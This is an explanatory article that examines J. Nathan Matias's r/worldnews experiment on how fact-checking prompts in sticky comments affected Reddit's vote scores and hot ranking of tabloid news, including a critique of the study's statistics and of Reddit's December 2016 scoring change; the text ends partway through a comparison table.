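# J. Nathan Matias's field experiment on fact-checking and Reddit's news ranking

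## What did the experiment test, and how was it run?

In the winter of 2016–17 J. Nathan Matias, then a doctoral candidate at MIT, ran a field experiment with the volunteer moderators of r/worldnews, a community of over 14 million subscribers on the discussion site Reddit. The experiment, a randomised trial on a live news page, tested whether asking readers to fact-check articles from unreliable news sites would change how Reddit's software ranked those articles. The moderators feared that the extra activity might push the articles up the page. Matias's paper, *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news* (*Scientific Reports*, 2023), reported that the articles moved down instead.

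Matias calls this kind of change a second-order effect, in which an attempt to influence people also changes the output of an algorithm that responds to them. In an earlier account of the same experiment, *Nudging Algorithms by Influencing Human Behavior* (2020), Matias called such an attempt an "AI nudge."

### Reddit, its moderators and its front page

Reddit is divided into communities called subreddits, each with its own subject. Users post links, which other users can comment on and upvote or downvote. Next to each post, Reddit shows a vote score, a single number based on those votes, but not who voted or how.

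Volunteers called moderators set and enforce the rules of each subreddit. They can remove posts and pin a message, called a sticky comment, to the top of a discussion so that everyone who opens it sees the message first. r/worldnews, which takes news from outside the United States, had about 70 moderators at the time. Nieman Lab reported in *Reddit’s /r/worldnews community used a series of nudges* (2017) that it was also one of the subreddits Reddit gave new users by default, which partly explains its size.

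Reddit ranks the posts in a subreddit in an order it calls "hot", which favours high scores and recent posts. Position in this ranking matters a great deal because the first page on a phone or a desktop tends to hold fewer than ten articles, and r/worldnews received an average of 914 a day in the six weeks from mid-September 2016.

About 2.4% of those, some 22 a day, came from news sites that readers often reported to the moderators as inaccurate, badly sourced or sensational. The moderators left 46% of them up. Removing the rest only partly helped, because people could read and argue about an article for several hours before a moderator got to it. Moderators also told Matias that Reddit's ranking often displayed these articles prominently.

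### The feedback loop that the moderators feared

The moderators wanted to ask readers to check such stories. Their worry was about what Reddit's software would do with the result.

Take a post from January 2017 with the headline "Spanish Terror Attack: Gunman enters supermarket, shouts Allahu Akbar". The moderators eventually removed it, with the label "Misleading Title". Suppose that a sticky comment had asked readers to check it. The feared sequence runs like this:

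1. Readers who would otherwise have scrolled past open the discussion, look for Spanish reports of the incident and post links to them. Others reply.
2. The number of comments climbs. If the ranking algorithm counts comments as a sign of popularity, the article moves up.
3. Even if the algorithm ignores comments, people do not. A busy discussion looks popular, so more readers click on it, and some of them upvote the article.
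4. The article reaches a better position and more people see the headline. Many of them never open the discussion, which is where the corrections are.
5. Some of the new arrivals vote and comment in their turn, and the cycle starts again from a higher place.

This is an example of human–algorithm feedback, in which an algorithm responds to what people do and its output then changes what they do next. A fact-check reaches people who open the discussion, while a higher ranking shows the misleading headline to everyone who looks at the list. A fact-checking campaign could therefore persuade everyone who reads the fact-checks and still leave the public worse informed.

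Matias cites some evidence for the herding in step 3. In an experiment on a website that displayed ratings to readers, a single positive rating planted by researchers raised the final ratings of content by 25% on average.

The moderators' fear also had a precedent, although neither they nor Matias knew of it yet. In the 2023 interview *How Citizen Science is Helping to Improve Human-Algorithm Behavior*, Matias described the Panzagar campaign in Myanmar, in which a peace group encouraged understanding in the years before the mass killing of the Rohingya. According to its organisers, Facebook's ranking algorithms counted the campaign's messages as a sign that hateful posts were popular and showed those posts to more people. This effect was not measured, and nobody had a comparison group like the one the r/worldnews trial would use.

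### What Reddit's published code does

Reddit had once made much of its software public, including a short function for the hot ranking. Miller (2015), in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, sets it out and explains it. Each post gets a number, and the software lists posts from the highest number to the lowest:

hot = s × log₁₀(max(|U − D|, 1)) + t / 45,000

U is the number of upvotes and D the number of downvotes. The factor s is 1 if upvotes lead, −1 if downvotes lead and 0 if they are level. The time t is the number of seconds from a fixed moment in December 2005 to the post's submission. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes, the formula simplifies to the base-10 logarithm of U − D, plus t/45,000.

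Newer posts overtake older ones because each new post starts with a slightly larger time term. A post's own number doesn't fall with age, since its posting time is fixed. Because the formula uses a logarithm, each tenfold increase in net votes adds 1 to a post's number, whether from 10 to 100 or from 100 to 1,000. Posting 45,000 seconds later also adds 1, so a tenfold lead in net votes makes up for being 12.5 hours older. mitodl's *Sorting*, the documentation for software that uses a copy of Reddit's code, gives the same figure.

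If the supermarket story has 400 net votes, its vote term is log₁₀ 400, or about 2.60. Halving the net votes to 200 lowers the term by 0.30, to about 2.30. Multiplied by 45,000, that is roughly 13,500 seconds, or 3.8 hours, a heavy penalty on a page where the news turns over all day. A noon post with 200 net votes would rank level with an otherwise identical post from about 8:15 that morning with 400. Halving has the same effect from any starting point as long as net votes stay positive, so a fall from 4,000 to 2,000 also lowers the term by 0.30.

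This function does not use comments. Nieman Lab wrote at the time that Reddit's ranking was based partly on commenting activity, but the published code doesn't support that. If the live system matched the code, comments could affect an article's rank only indirectly, through herding. Miller points out that the formula uses the difference between upvotes and downvotes and ignores their ratio, so it favours posts that attract a lot of votes, even when many of them are hostile. An article with 600 upvotes and 500 downvotes scores the same as one with 100 upvotes and no downvotes. Controversy can therefore still lift an article by bringing in more voters, provided that slightly more of them approve than disapprove.

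Reddit's live ranking system did not exactly match its published code, which the company described as incomplete and out of date. Reddit also kept parts of the system obscure to make manipulation harder. In January 2017, a Reddit employee confirmed to Matias by email that the software then in use differed from the public version, but said that, of two posts of similar age, the one with the higher score would still tend to rank higher. Matias checked this against snapshots of the top 100 posts in r/worldnews, covering 4,324 posts. Posts with higher scores tended to rank higher, and older posts tended to rank lower. A post's position also depended on the scores and ages of the posts around it. The formula is therefore a fair guide to whether votes push an article up or down, but a poor basis for predicting its exact position.

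### The predictions

Matias pre-registered the experiment, publicly recording the hypotheses and planned analysis before the results were known. The first prediction about the algorithm was that encouraging readers to fact-check would bring more comments and votes, and so raise an article's position in the ranking. The second was that adding a request to downvote unreliable articles would reduce that rise.

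The 2023 paper gives a weaker and a stronger version of the second prediction. In one passage, Matias writes that the request to downvote "might dampen" the effect of fact-checking. In another, he recalls predicting that the request would push articles below those in both other groups, including the articles that carried no message. Either version follows from the published formula, in which a downvote subtracts directly from an article's score.

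The first prediction had a weaker technical basis. It came from hours of video and text conversations with dozens of community leaders over several months. Their experience suggested that comments affected rankings, either as a direct input or because readers took a long discussion as a sign of popularity. Matias notes that security researchers would call this a low-information hypothesis, meaning that whoever holds it knows only part of how the target system works, as is normal for anyone outside the company, including moderators.

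### Three conditions

The moderators chose a list of news sites that were often linked in the subreddit and that readers routinely complained about. Matias names eight domains: dailymail.co.uk, express.co.uk, mirror.co.uk, thesun.co.uk, dailystar.co.uk, metro.co.uk, news.com.au and nypost.com. Most are British tabloids, partly because r/worldnews does not accept domestic American news. The experiment selected articles by source, so an accurate report in the *Daily Mail* was as eligible as an invented one. The moderators kept no matching list of trusted sites for comparison.

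Each new article from a listed site went at random into one of three conditions:

- In the **control condition**, the software did nothing.
- In the **fact-checking condition**, a sticky comment encouraged readers to look into the story and to post links to further evidence about it.
- In the **fact-checking and voting condition**, the sticky comment made the same request and added a sentence suggesting that readers downvote the article, which could lower its place in the ranking. By Nieman Lab's report, they were to do so "if you can't independently verify these claims".

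The standard in that last phrase is whether a reader can confirm the story, so readers might also downvote a true report that no other outlet had picked up yet.

Both messages asked readers to work together in the main discussion, where they could see and reply to each other's links. Some other crowdsourced schemes collect private ratings of individual claims from people who never talk to one another.

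The trial had no condition with a neutral sticky comment, such as a reminder of the subreddit's rules. Any difference between articles with and without a sticky comment could therefore be due to the request to fact-check or to the presence of an official message at the top of the page. The second explanation has some support from Matias's earlier experiment in r/science, where sticky comments that stated the rules made newcomers more likely to follow them.

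### Random assignment and the CivilServant software

A program called CivilServant ran the trial. Matias wrote it for a doctoral dissertation, with contributions from Merry Mou. *CivilServant: Community-Led Experiments in Platform Governance* (Matias and Mou, 2018) presents it as a tool that lets online communities test their own policies and repeat one another's tests. According to *CivilServant* (Citizens and Technology Lab, 2025), moderators choose which permissions to give the program's account. The program then detects new posts, assigns them to conditions, posts the sticky comments and stores the data.

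The moderators of r/worldnews gave the experiment's software the same access they had. It checked for new articles every sixty seconds so that a sticky comment could be posted early in a discussion.

The program assigned articles in blocks of 12, in order of arrival, with four articles from each block going into each condition. This gave each condition an equal share of every stretch of time. Assigning each article separately at random could by chance have put many of the fact-checking articles into a week of unusual news, although the groups would have been similar in the long run. When a software error spoiled the data for part of a block, Matias dropped the whole block to keep the groups equal.

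The experiment assigned conditions to discussions rather than to people, so the same reader could see a request to fact-check under one article, a request to downvote under the next and no message under a third. The experiment could therefore measure how a message affected a discussion, but not how any one person's habits changed over time.

### What the software recorded

To measure the effect on people's behavior, Matias recorded whether each comment contained at least one link to further evidence. Links to other Reddit discussions or to image-hosting sites did not count, and 2,773 comments had only links of those kinds. The analysis also left out the experiment's own sticky comments and 345 comments from five common bots. Nobody judged the quality of the remaining links, so a link to another tabloid with the same story counted as evidence, as did a link to a police statement. Shortly before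 the trial began, about 5% of the comments on articles from these sites contained a link of some kind.

To measure how the algorithm ranked articles, the software recorded each article's vote score and the top 300 places in the hot ranking every four minutes. Matias followed each article's rank for its first seven hours, which gives 105 readings per article. The ranks are numbered in reverse, so 300 is the most prominent place and 1 the least, while 0 means the article was not in the top 300. An article also drops to 0 when a moderator removes it, and stays there unless a moderator reinstates it. The pre-registered test used only the highest position each article reached in those seven hours.

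The three kinds of data do not cover the same articles.

| Data | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Discussions in the trial | 1,104 | 7 December 2016 to 15 February 2017 |
| Comments | 35,090, in 869 of the discussions | 7 December 2016 to 15 February 2017 |
| Rank positions | 516 articles | 13 January to 15 February 2017 |

The trial began on 27 November 2016, but Reddit changed its scoring in early December, and the 2023 paper leaves out everything before 7 December. The 1,104 discussions make 92 complete blocks, with 368 in each condition. The 235 discussions missing from the comment data drew no qualifying comments.

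The rank data are the least complete, although the experiment's purpose was to study ranking. At first the program collected only the top 100 positions, fewer than Matias had intended. Records of the top 300 start on 13 January and cover 43 blocks, or 172 articles per condition, less than half of the trial.

### Consent

MIT's ethics board, the Committee on the Use of Humans as Experimental Subjects, approved the study and waived the requirement for informed consent from each reader, which would hardly have been practical to get with 14 million subscribers and a public page. Because of the waiver, Matias sought consent from the community as a whole, and he reports having received it. The paper's main text does not specify who gave it. It describes conversations with community leaders, and the moderators chose the sites and allowed the software to run. The moderators had authority over the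 subreddit's rules and could post sticky comments without any experiment, but individual readers had no say in whether to take part.

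## What did the 2023 paper find, and how strong is the evidence?

The sticky comments asked readers to link to evidence, and in both conditions that had one, each comment was more likely to include such a link than a comment in the control condition. Matias reports p-values of 0.003 for the fact-checking condition and 0.032 for the fact-checking and voting condition. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the message had no effect, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

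The figures come from a logistic regression, a model for yes-or-no outcomes, fitted to all 35,090 comments. One argument can produce a dozen links, so comments under the same article are not independent, and the calculation allows for clustering within discussions. The pre-registered plan also called for a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter significance threshold when there is more than one comparison. It is unclear whether the printed p-values already include it. If they don't, the threshold for two comparisons is 0.025, and the result for the fact-checking and voting condition narrowly misses it. The result for the fact-checking condition is significant either way.

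### The pre-registered test of rank

The pre-registered outcome for the algorithm was the highest rank position an article reached in its first seven hours. Matias used a linear regression to compare the average peak across the three conditions and found no distinguishable effect of either message. He reports different p-values in the results (0.079 for fact-checking, 0.187 for fact-checking and voting) and the methods (0.088 and 0.193). The Bonferroni correction can't explain the difference, because it would double the values. All four are above 0.05, so the discrepancy does not affect the conclusion.

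This null result does not show that the messages had no effect. The peak is a crude measure because it uses only one of 105 readings. An article that peaks at position 280 for four minutes gets the same value as one that stays there for three hours. With 172 articles per condition, on a page where most posts fall in rank and a few rise sharply, a moderate effect could easily go undetected.

Matias suggests interference as a more specific reason. Articles compete for places in the same ranking, so treating one article can change another's outcome, and the pre-registered model did not account for this.

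### The exploratory model

Matias then fitted a different model, chosen after the pre-registered test had failed. It is a set of 105 linear regressions, one for each four-minute reading over the seven hours, and each has the same form:

Positionₜ = α + β₁TA + β₂TB + β₃Pₜ + β₄SAₜ + β₅SBₜ + ε

- **Positionₜ** is the article's rank position at time t after its submission, from 300 at the top of the page down to 0 for absent.
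- **α** is the baseline, the predicted position of a control article when the other terms are zero.
- **TA** is 1 for an article in the fact-checking condition and 0 otherwise. β₁ is therefore the average difference in places between those articles and control articles, other terms being equal. **TB** and β₂ do the same job for the fact-checking and voting condition.
- **Pₜ** records whether moderators had left the article up or removed it.
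- **SAₜ** and **SBₜ** count the other articles in the top 300 at that moment that carried each of the two messages. They are the adjustment for interference.
- **ε** is everything else, such as how interesting the story was.

In the fact-checking condition, β₁ was negative and reached about −25, meaning that the typical fact-checked article was at that point about 25 places lower than a comparable control article. Matias found no discernible effect in the fact-checking and voting condition, and the estimate was never lower than the one for fact-checking alone. This contradicts the prediction that asking for downvotes would push articles furthest down.

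The 2023 paper reports that the fact-checking and voting condition could not be distinguished from either of the other two. The results therefore do not show that the extra sentence about downvoting cancelled the effect. Matias wrote in the abstract of the 2020 preprint that "only the fact-checking condition reduced an article's algorithmic ranking", which could suggest that it did. But one effect can be distinguishable from zero and another not, even when the difference between them is within the range of chance.

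In the fact-checking condition, the effect was too small to detect during an article's first few minutes. It grew quickly over the first hour, peaked shortly afterwards and then faded gradually. Matias summarised this pattern with a cubic curve, which can bend twice, plotted against the logarithm of the article's age to give more space to the early minutes, when the effect changed fastest.

The gap between the conditions opened and then closed, which fits how the page works. New articles start at similar positions, some climb, and nearly all eventually drop out of sight, so their positions can differ most in the middle of that period. The curve is weak evidence that the message caused the difference, because the gap would also have opened and closed this way if the control condition had happened to draw more of the popular stories.

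Matias also ran regressions with vote score in place of rank position. Both messages lowered the score compared with the control condition over the first 200 minutes, the period he plots. In the abstract, he reports this result for all 1,104 discussions, but the equation includes the counts of treated articles in the top 300, and complete records of the top 300 exist for only 516 discussions. A single unusual article can also distort the score regressions more than the rank regressions. In a group of 172 articles, one story with 17,200 net votes adds 100 to the average score, while one that rises from outside the top 300 to first place improves the average rank by less than two places.

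### What a fall of 25 places means

The fall of 25 places is the largest average effect at any one moment, estimated on 516 articles rather than the full 1,104. The average fall over seven hours must have been smaller. Matias did not make these distinctions in the 2023 interview, when he said that "across 1,104 discussions" the fact-checked articles were promoted less, "enough to take them off the site's front page on average". The rank data also cover only the listing inside r/worldnews, not Reddit's front page.

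An article at the top of that listing would certainly leave the first screen if it fell 25 places, but most articles were never at the top. One that fell from position 150 to 125 was out of most readers' sight before and after. The average would be the same whether every article slipped 25 places or about 14 of the 172 dropped from the top off the listing entirely, but the effects on readers would be very different. Counting the articles that reached the first ten places would answer the moderators' question more directly.

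Picking the largest of 105 estimates also tends to exaggerate the effect, because chance has usually pushed that estimate in the same direction as the effect. Matias corrected the exploratory analysis for three comparisons, not for a search across 105 moments. Correcting for 105 separate tests would be far too strict, however, because the readings are closely related. An article that is low after 60 minutes will usually be low after 64. A long run of negative estimates therefore shouldn't be counted as many separate confirmations, since they all come from the same 516 articles.

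Removed articles, however, shrink the average effect, because they have a position of 0 whatever message they carried. If moderators had removed a quarter of the articles in each condition by the time of the peak, a fall of 25 places overall would mean a fall of about 33 among the articles still up.

### An exploratory result after a null

Pre-registration is meant to stop researchers from trying several analyses and reporting only the one that finds an effect. The pre-registered test of rank found no distinguishable effect, but a later test did. Matias discloses this in the body of the 2023 paper, where he calls the later test exploratory and post hoc. However, the abstracts of the paper and the 2020 preprint both report the fall in rank without mentioning the null result.

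A ranking changes all day, so the second analysis makes better use of the data by following it every four minutes. But the new model differs from the registered one in at least three ways: it uses position at each moment instead of the peak, it adjusts for removal, and it adjusts for other treated articles. Any of these changes could explain the different result, so the difference does not show that interference hid the effect the first time. Running the registered test again with the interference terms added would separate that explanation from the others.

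Researchers normally test an exploratory finding by running a new trial with the model fixed beforehand. The organisers of Matias's project wanted such a trial, and in CivilServant's *Reddit Mods*, an appeal to volunteer moderators, they asked for communities willing to repeat the fact-checking study and measure its effect on article rankings. They also wrote, in CivilServant's *Gathering the Custodians of the Internet*, that problems this complicated need evidence from more than one study. The 2023 paper reports only the original trial.

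### How much could interference matter?

Suppose a fact-checked article sinks from position 200 to 175. The 25 articles it passes each move up one place. If some of them are controls, the control group ranks higher than it would have without any messages, and the gap between the groups overstates the effect. Matias lists this as the study's first limitation and cautions that it may remain even after the adjustment.

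The adjustment is rough. SAₜ and SBₜ count treated articles anywhere in the top 300, and the equation gives each one the same influence on every other article, even though an article that moves from position 200 to 175 doesn't directly affect one at position 290.

Even so, direct displacement was probably small. A control article gains only one place when a treated article drops past it, however far the treated article falls. The trial took in about 15 articles a day. A third were controls, and moderators removed many of the treated ones. The top 300 probably held fewer than ten treated articles at any time, so a control article was very unlikely to gain ten places this way, and most would have gained far fewer. Control articles could also have gained indirectly, without that limit, if readers who lost interest in one story voted for another, which then climbed and attracted more votes. But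 those readers had hundreds of other posts to choose from, and few were controls.

So few treated articles were in the ranking that interference is unlikely to account for most of the 25-place gap. It is also a doubtful explanation for the pre-registered null result.

Matias also notes that an article's rank depends on what else people have posted, so the same message could have a different or even opposite effect when the supply of news changes. No adjustment can remove this limitation.

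### Adjusting for removal

Random assignment makes the three groups comparable at the start. Adjusting for a later event can undo that if the treatment affects the event, as it may affect removal by moderators. For example, the fact-checking message might lead readers to expose the most lurid stories, which moderators then remove. The remaining fact-checked articles would be less lurid than the remaining control articles. They might rank lower for that reason, but the difference would appear in the model as an effect of the message.

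There is some evidence against this. In a public interim report dated 31 January 2017, Matias analyzed the first 840 posts and found no detectable difference from either message in the chance that moderators would leave an article up. About 45% of control articles stayed up, compared with about 48% in the fact-checking condition, though the fact-checking figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 39% to 56%.

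Rank may also affect removal, since a prominent article gets more complaints. The timing of the removal variable therefore matters, and the paper describes it in two ways. In one passage, the variable records whether moderators had removed the article by the time of the reading. In another, it records whether the article had been conclusively removed by the end of the experiment. If the regressions used the second version, an article that climbed for five hours and was then removed would count as removed from its first minute. Comparing the groups as randomised, without the removal variable, would show how much the results depend on it.

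### The longer trial and the early publicity

Matias planned to stop at 660 posts, but he started the analysis late and the software kept collecting data. The interim report used 840 posts, up to 20 January, and the trial then continued until 15 February. Extending a trial is risky when a researcher keeps checking the results and stops once they look good, because chance alone will eventually produce a significant difference. Nothing suggests that Matias did this. The first overrun came from the delay, and Matias could not test the top 300 ranks in the interim report because the software had only started recording them on 13 January.

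Without the extension, the trial would also have produced no top 300 rank result. At its usual pace, it would have reached post 660, its scheduled end, around 8 January, five days before the rank records began. Roughly 400 of the 516 articles arrived after the interim report's cut-off, so most of the rank data come from posts that report did not cover. By then, though, Matias knew that the fact-checking message had been followed by lower vote scores, and could have recorded a revised prediction and model before going further.

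The interim results were also public while the experiment was still running. On 2 February, with 13 days of the trial left, the Nieman Lab article mentioned earlier, *Reddit’s /r/worldnews community used a series of nudges to push users* (Bilton, 2017), described both messages and reported that encouraging fact-checking had halved the scores of tabloid stories. Readers who had seen the article could then downvote with more confidence, or upvote in protest. There may have been too few of them to matter in so large a community, but votes in the first minutes after a story is posted count heavily. Matias warns that the study can't be used to predict what would happen among "competing actors aware of this study's findings", and such actors could have read the interim findings during close to half of the period with rank data. Repeating the analysis on articles posted before 31 January would test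 whether the publicity affected the results, though with a much smaller sample.

### Did readers post more evidence in total?

Matias estimates that encouraging fact-checking could cause 27 more comments a day to include a link, in a community that made 494 comments a day on articles from these sites. The 494 is the daily average across all three conditions (35,090 comments over 71 days). Matias appears to assume that the number of comments stays fixed and only the share with links rises, by about 5.5 percentage points (27 out of 494).

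But the number of comments differed across conditions. Discussions averaged 12 comments in the fact-checking condition, 22 in the fact-checking and voting condition, and 61 in the control condition. These averages include discussions with no comments, since multiplying each by 368 discussions and adding the results gives 34,960 comments, almost exactly the number in the trial.

A message can raise the share of linking comments by adding some, or by putting off people who would have written something else. For the fact-checking condition to match the control condition in linking comments per discussion, the share would have to be about five times as high, because the discussions were about a fifth as long. The interim data give an idea of the actual shares. About 3.5% of control comments had a link, and Bilton gives the increases as 1.28 percentage points with the fact-checking message and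 1.47 with the voting request added. Combined with the final comment counts, they suggest the following:

| Condition | Mean comments | Share with a link (interim) | Linking comments per discussion (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 61 | 3.5% | 2.2 |
| Fact-checking | 12 | 4.8% | 0.6 |
| Fact-checking and voting | 22 | 5.0% | 1.1 |

If the rise was the larger one implied by the 27 comments a day, the share in the fact-checking condition would be about 9%, or 1.1 linking comments per discussion, which is still half the control figure. On these numbers, giving every article the fact-checking message would have produced about 17 to 25 fewer linking comments a day than giving it to none, instead of 27 more.

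The weak point in the estimate is the mean of 61, because a few enormous discussions can dominate an average. The gap between 12 and 61 is about 18,000 comments over 368 discussions, and nine threads of 2,000 comments each would account for all of it. The paper's main text gives no medians or significance test for the comment counts. The interim analysis had suggested the opposite effect, with Bilton reporting that the messages doubled the number of comments with links. That analysis included 144 posts from before Reddit changed its scoring, which the final sample excludes, and lacked the roughly 400 posts that came later.

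Matias also notes that the discussions may be shorter because the articles ranked lower, since fewer people see an article further down the page. The drop in comments with links would then partly reflect the headline reaching fewer readers, which is what the moderators wanted. People who opened a fact-checked discussion found a higher proportion of comments with links, but probably fewer links overall.

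## Why did the articles sink, and did the effect depend on Reddit's algorithm?

The articles most likely sank because of votes. Articles with either message had lower vote scores than control articles, and Reddit's hot ranking favours high scores. In the 2023 paper, Matias calls the effect on voting "likely one mechanism" behind the fall in rank, and the data hardly support a stronger claim.

Matias measured the link between score and rank only roughly. In the interim report's model of the top 100, an extra 1,000 points was associated with a rank just 1.8 places better. This estimate is small, but the model is linear, so it treats a rise from 10 points to 1,010 the same as a rise from 20,000 to 21,000. Reddit's published formula uses a logarithm, so the first rise helps a post as much as being 25 hours newer, and the second as much as being about 16 minutes newer.

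The logarithm may also explain why both messages lowered scores but only the fact-checking message detectably lowered articles' rank. A very popular story can lose thousands of votes, enough to lower its group's average score, and stay near the top of the page.

Reddit shows only the net score, so different voting behaviour could produce the same fall. Suppose an article that would have reached 400 points gets 200. Perhaps 100 readers downvoted it instead of upvoting it, or 200 extra readers downvoted it. Or perhaps 200 readers who would have upvoted it never saw it because it had already dropped in the rankings, in which case the low score is partly a result of the low rank. Matias had no access to individual votes, so he could not tell these possibilities apart.

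The people who posted evidence were too few to lower the scores much by themselves. According to the interim report, 840 discussions produced 930 comments with links, including 81 from the person who had submitted the article. Most of the drop must have come from readers who saw the message or the links but posted no evidence themselves.

The number of comments may also have affected an article's rank, but this can't be checked without Reddit's live code. Articles with a message had much shorter discussions in the final data, so a ranking system that counted comments would have ranked them lower. In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues studied a different Reddit feed, r/popular, using data from 2022 and 2023. They compared similar posts and estimated that more than 11 comments in ten minutes raised a post's odds of moving up by about 11%. They also estimated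 that climbing at least one place made comments arrive 8% faster. Short discussions could therefore be a cause of low rank, a consequence of it, or both. However, data from r/popular in 2022 and 2023 are weak evidence about r/worldnews in early 2017.

### Why didn't the request to downvote push articles lower?

The two messages' effects on rank were too close to tell apart, so there may be no difference to explain there. The vote scores in the interim report differed more. After Reddit's December change, articles in the fact-checking condition averaged 0.49 times the control score at 24 hours. Articles in the fact-checking and voting condition averaged 1.31 times the control score, which is far from 0.49, though the difference from the control could be due to chance.

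In a later talk, Matias went through four possible reasons. They are recorded in Joho the Blog's *[liveblog] Nathan Matias on The Social impact of real-time algorithm decisions*, a listener's notes that come with a warning about bad paraphrasing.

The moderators thought the fact-checking message gave commenters a constructive way to deal with sources they despised, so commenters left fewer negative comments. The shorter discussions in the final data fit this theory, but Matias did not measure how hostile the comments were, and his interim report found that the messages increased commenting. The theory also doesn't by itself explain why a sentence about downvoting would undo the benefit.

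Another possibility is reactance, in which people defy an instruction because they resent it. Matias told Nieman Lab that some readers may have disliked moderators encouraging downvotes and "decided to do the opposite". One of the interim models gives this some indirect support. It separates articles that moderators left up from those they removed:

| Score relative to control | Left up | Removed |
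|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Fact-checking and voting | 2.12 | 0.70 |

Spiteful upvotes could have produced the 2.12 figure, but so could readers following the message's instructions. It asked them to downvote what they could not verify, and some may have upvoted reports they had confirmed, which moderators were also more likely to leave up. The comparison is weak in any case, because moderators often removed articles after voting had begun. In the 2023 analysis, the voting condition's scores were lower than the control group's, so any spiteful upvotes there were too few to cancel the other effects.

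Readers may also have recruited friends to vote. Reddit could check for bursts of votes from unusual accounts, but Matias could not, and there is no evidence either way.

The last suggestion is that asking people to do two tasks delayed the downvotes, because they looked for evidence first and voted later, when a vote had less influence. An experiment by Glenski and Weninger (2016), reported in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, counts against this. They randomly gave 93,019 Reddit posts an upvote, a downvote or no vote, after a delay of up to 60 minutes. One upvote raised the final score by 11% on average, and one downvote lowered it by about 5%. Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* quotes their surprise that the delay "generally did not have a significant effect" on the final score. However, they tested single votes across the whole site and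 measured final scores rather than how long posts stayed near the top of the page.

### What Reddit changed in December 2016

On 6 December 2016, nine days into the trial, Reddit changed the scores it displayed. Christopher Slowe, the company's founding engineer, explained that Reddit had been altering displayed scores according to hidden rules so that spammers could not see whether their votes were working (Robertson, 2016, *Reddit upvotes and downvotes are about to be less fictional*). As a side effect, the rules could hold scores down and make it look as though crowds were downvoting a post. One user described posts repeatedly losing half their points.

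Reddit removed many of these rules and recalculated the scores of older posts, which raised many of those scores. It kept a small random adjustment to make cheating harder.

Slowe's explanation, as Robertson reports it, concerns the displayed numbers and leaves open whether the ranking changed too. Earlier that year, Glenski and Weninger had noted that Reddit's administrators called the rankings accurate even where the displayed scores were not. If that was true, the ranking already used more accurate numbers than readers saw, and correcting the display would not necessarily have changed it. But Matias wrote in the interim report that the change had some effect on rankings, and in the 2023 paper he states that Reddit changed the design of its ranking algorithms and the measurements that went into them.

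### The effect before and after the change

The change happened to fall between two randomisation blocks, so Matias could compare the periods before and after it without splitting a block. He compared the 144 articles from before the change, 48 in each condition, with 580 later ones that were at least 13,000 minutes (about nine days) old. By that age, Reddit had calculated every article's score by the new method.

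He fitted a negative binomial regression, a model for counts that vary widely. Its coefficients are natural logarithms of ratios, so raising e to a coefficient gives a multiple of the control group's score. The effect after the change is the original coefficient plus a second one for the difference between the periods:

- Fact-checking before: exp(2.41) = 11.1
- Fact-checking after: exp(2.41 − 3.36) = 0.39
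- Fact-checking and voting before: exp(1.51) = 4.5
- Fact-checking and voting after: exp(1.51 − 1.22) = 1.34

The same coefficients give a predicted score for an article that moderators left up:

| Condition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 48 | 99 |
| Fact-checking | 539 | 38 |
| Fact-checking and voting | 219 | 133 |

For the first nine days, the results matched what Matias and the moderators had feared. Fact-checked articles scored far above the controls, and the request to downvote seemed to reduce the increase. Afterwards, articles with the fact-checking message had much lower scores.

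Matias's interim report overstates three increases by writing ratios as percentages. It describes the early figures as increases of 1,111.6% and 453.26%, but a score 11.1 times as high is an increase of about 1,010%, and one 4.5 times as high is an increase of about 350%. Likewise, the later "134.3% increase" is an increase of 34%.

Matias also calls that later increase statistically significant, but the significance marker in the printed results applies to the difference between the two periods. The standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 0.24 around the later coefficient of 0.29, so the 34% increase could easily be chance.

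Matias writes that the model uses scores after 13,000 minutes, but the printed code appears to use scores after 24 hours. If the model did use the 24-hour scores, most of the early ones came from the old system. It would then be unsafe to compare the sizes of scores across the two periods, including the apparent doubling in the control group. The old system probably didn't create the early gap between the conditions, though, because it held down high scores, which should have made an elevenfold gap look smaller.

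### What could have reversed the effect?

The timing suggests that the change to Reddit's algorithm reversed the effect, and Matias treated the change as a natural experiment while accepting that he could not prove it was the cause. It's harder to see how the change would do this, since removing a cap should raise the scores of popular posts in every condition. Instead, the predicted score doubled in the control condition and fell to about a fourteenth of its earlier value in the fact-checking condition.

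One possible explanation is that the fact-checking message always reduced an article's votes, but the old ranking rewarded comments enough to outweigh that loss by showing the article to more voters. Once Reddit removed that reward, only the loss would remain. However, Robertson does not mention comments when reporting Slowe's explanation, and the published ranking code did not use them.

Matias also suggested that the community may have needed a few weeks to settle into its usual response. A new kind of official message might have attracted curious readers who later learned to ignore it. However, the software had put a message on only 96 articles before the change, on a page that received roughly 900 new articles a day, so most readers could have seen very few of the messages. The regulars who vote on new posts may have adjusted that quickly, but this explanation would be more convincing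 if the effect faded gradually. Plotting the effect block by block would help check this, although each block has only four articles per condition.

Chance is a more plausible explanation for the result than the interim report suggests. The early coefficient for fact-checking is more than five times its standard error, which would normally make chance very unlikely. But that holds only if the model describes the spread of scores well, and Reddit scores are extremely uneven. Glenski and Weninger measured a skewness of 11.2 in the scores of the posts they studied (a symmetrical distribution has a skewness of zero) and warned that ordinary significance tests can be unreliable with such data.

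By a rough calculation, three articles with 5,000 points each would account for the whole difference in points. If moderators left up a little under half the early articles, as they did over the whole trial, the model's average for a control article is about 31 points. The 48 control articles would then total about 1,500 points and the 48 fact-checked articles about 16,500, a gap of 15,000. Matias mentions two very popular posts whose displayed scores jumped at the change, so it matters which conditions they were in.

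The ratios of 11.1 and 4.5 support each other less than they seem to, because both use the same 48 control articles. If those articles were unusually dull, both ratios would be higher.

A handful of popular stories is therefore at least as plausible an explanation as Reddit's software, and the two could have acted together. Matias could test this by comparing median scores, or by repeatedly shuffling the condition labels within each block and counting how often an elevenfold gap appears.

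### How the 2023 paper differs

Matias left the first nine days out of the 2023 analysis, which avoids mixing results from two scoring systems. But he does not mention in the paper's main text that the effect on scores had the opposite sign in those days. He describes the fall in rank as surprising and contrary to the prediction, without adding that the early scores had matched it. He also leaves the reversal out of the 2020 preprint's abstract, where he calls the result "contrary to expectations". Nieman Lab left it out of its 2017 article too, although Matias had described it in the report the article covered.

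The two analyses also disagree about the period they share.

| | Interim report | 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Discussions after the change | 696 | 1,104 |
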